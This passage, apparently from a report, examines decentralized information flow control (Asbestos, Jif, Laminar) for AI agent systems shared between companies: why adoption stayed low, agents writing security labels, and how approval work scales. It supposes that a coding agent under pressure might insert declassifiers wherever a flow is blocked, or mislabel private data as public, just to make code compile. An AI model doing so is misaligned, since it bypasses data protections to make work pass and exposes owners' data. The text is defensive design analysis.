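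In Asbestos's web server, only the programs that produced the pages were untrusted. The components that handled logins, the network and the database were trusted or had special privileges. The developers planned to divide some of them into smaller parts, but in the version they built, a flaw in the network component could have exposed every user's data.

An agent system can similarly leave its language model untrusted, but H would still have to trust T's operating system and the small label checker that runs on it.

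### Reasons for limited adoption

Researchers have offered several explanations of why so few programs use decentralized IFC. Cheng says that security-typed languages such as Jif make programmers learn a new language with a complex type system, and that operating system approaches work at a lower level than programmers want. Porter, Bond and colleagues, in *Practical Fine-Grained Information Flow Control Using Laminar*, add that language systems don't protect files and network connections, while operating system designs are either inefficient or imprecise.

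These explanations are plausible, but they come from people proposing alternatives, not from surveys of companies that had considered and rejected the technology. The measurements suggest that speed alone was not the obstacle for compute-heavy programs. Programmer effort and confusing failures probably mattered more, though lines of code are a poor measure of either.

Incentives may also have played a part, because a software company does the work of adding labels while much of the benefit goes to the people whose data it holds. A company that controls all its machines can often accept simpler protection. These incentives may be why GitHub's and Microsoft's agent tools use labels mainly to protect one organization from outside content, since the company that does that work also gets the benefit.

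### If agents write the labels

Coding agents should greatly reduce the work of rewriting a program in a language like Jif, adding labels to a large codebase, and keeping the labels current as the code changes. This is an inference, because none of these systems was built with coding agents. A compiler can check much of the agents' work by rejecting programs whose labels contradict one another.

The compiler can't check whether the labels match what the owner wants. If an agent marks the hospital's $40 ceiling as public, the program may compile without errors. An agent under pressure to make a program work may also add a declassifier wherever a flow is blocked, because that is the easiest fix, even though it is often wrong. H would therefore still have to review every place where code can release its data, and there could be more such places as agents write more code.

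Debugging should become easier within one company, where an agent can have permission to see all the data behind a failure. But when a message fails between companies H and T, each company's agent may be barred from seeing the other company's data about the failure. The agents could exchange explanations, but those would need labels too.

Other work grows with the number of companies in a task, no matter who writes the code. If each of n companies must decide whether each of the others may read the result, they must make n(n − 1) decisions in total, which is 2 for two companies, 90 for ten and 2,450 for fifty. Standing rules, such as one that lets any participant read the delivery dates, can cover many of these decisions, but each company still has to write its own rules and keep them up to date.

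Waiting for consent also becomes a problem. If each of 50 companies answers a request on time 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 50 answer on time in only about 61% of cases. Dividing a large task into deals between two or three companies would often be better, because each result would need few approvals. That isn't possible when the planner needs everyone's figures at once, for example to share a limited supply of gloves among 50 hospitals.
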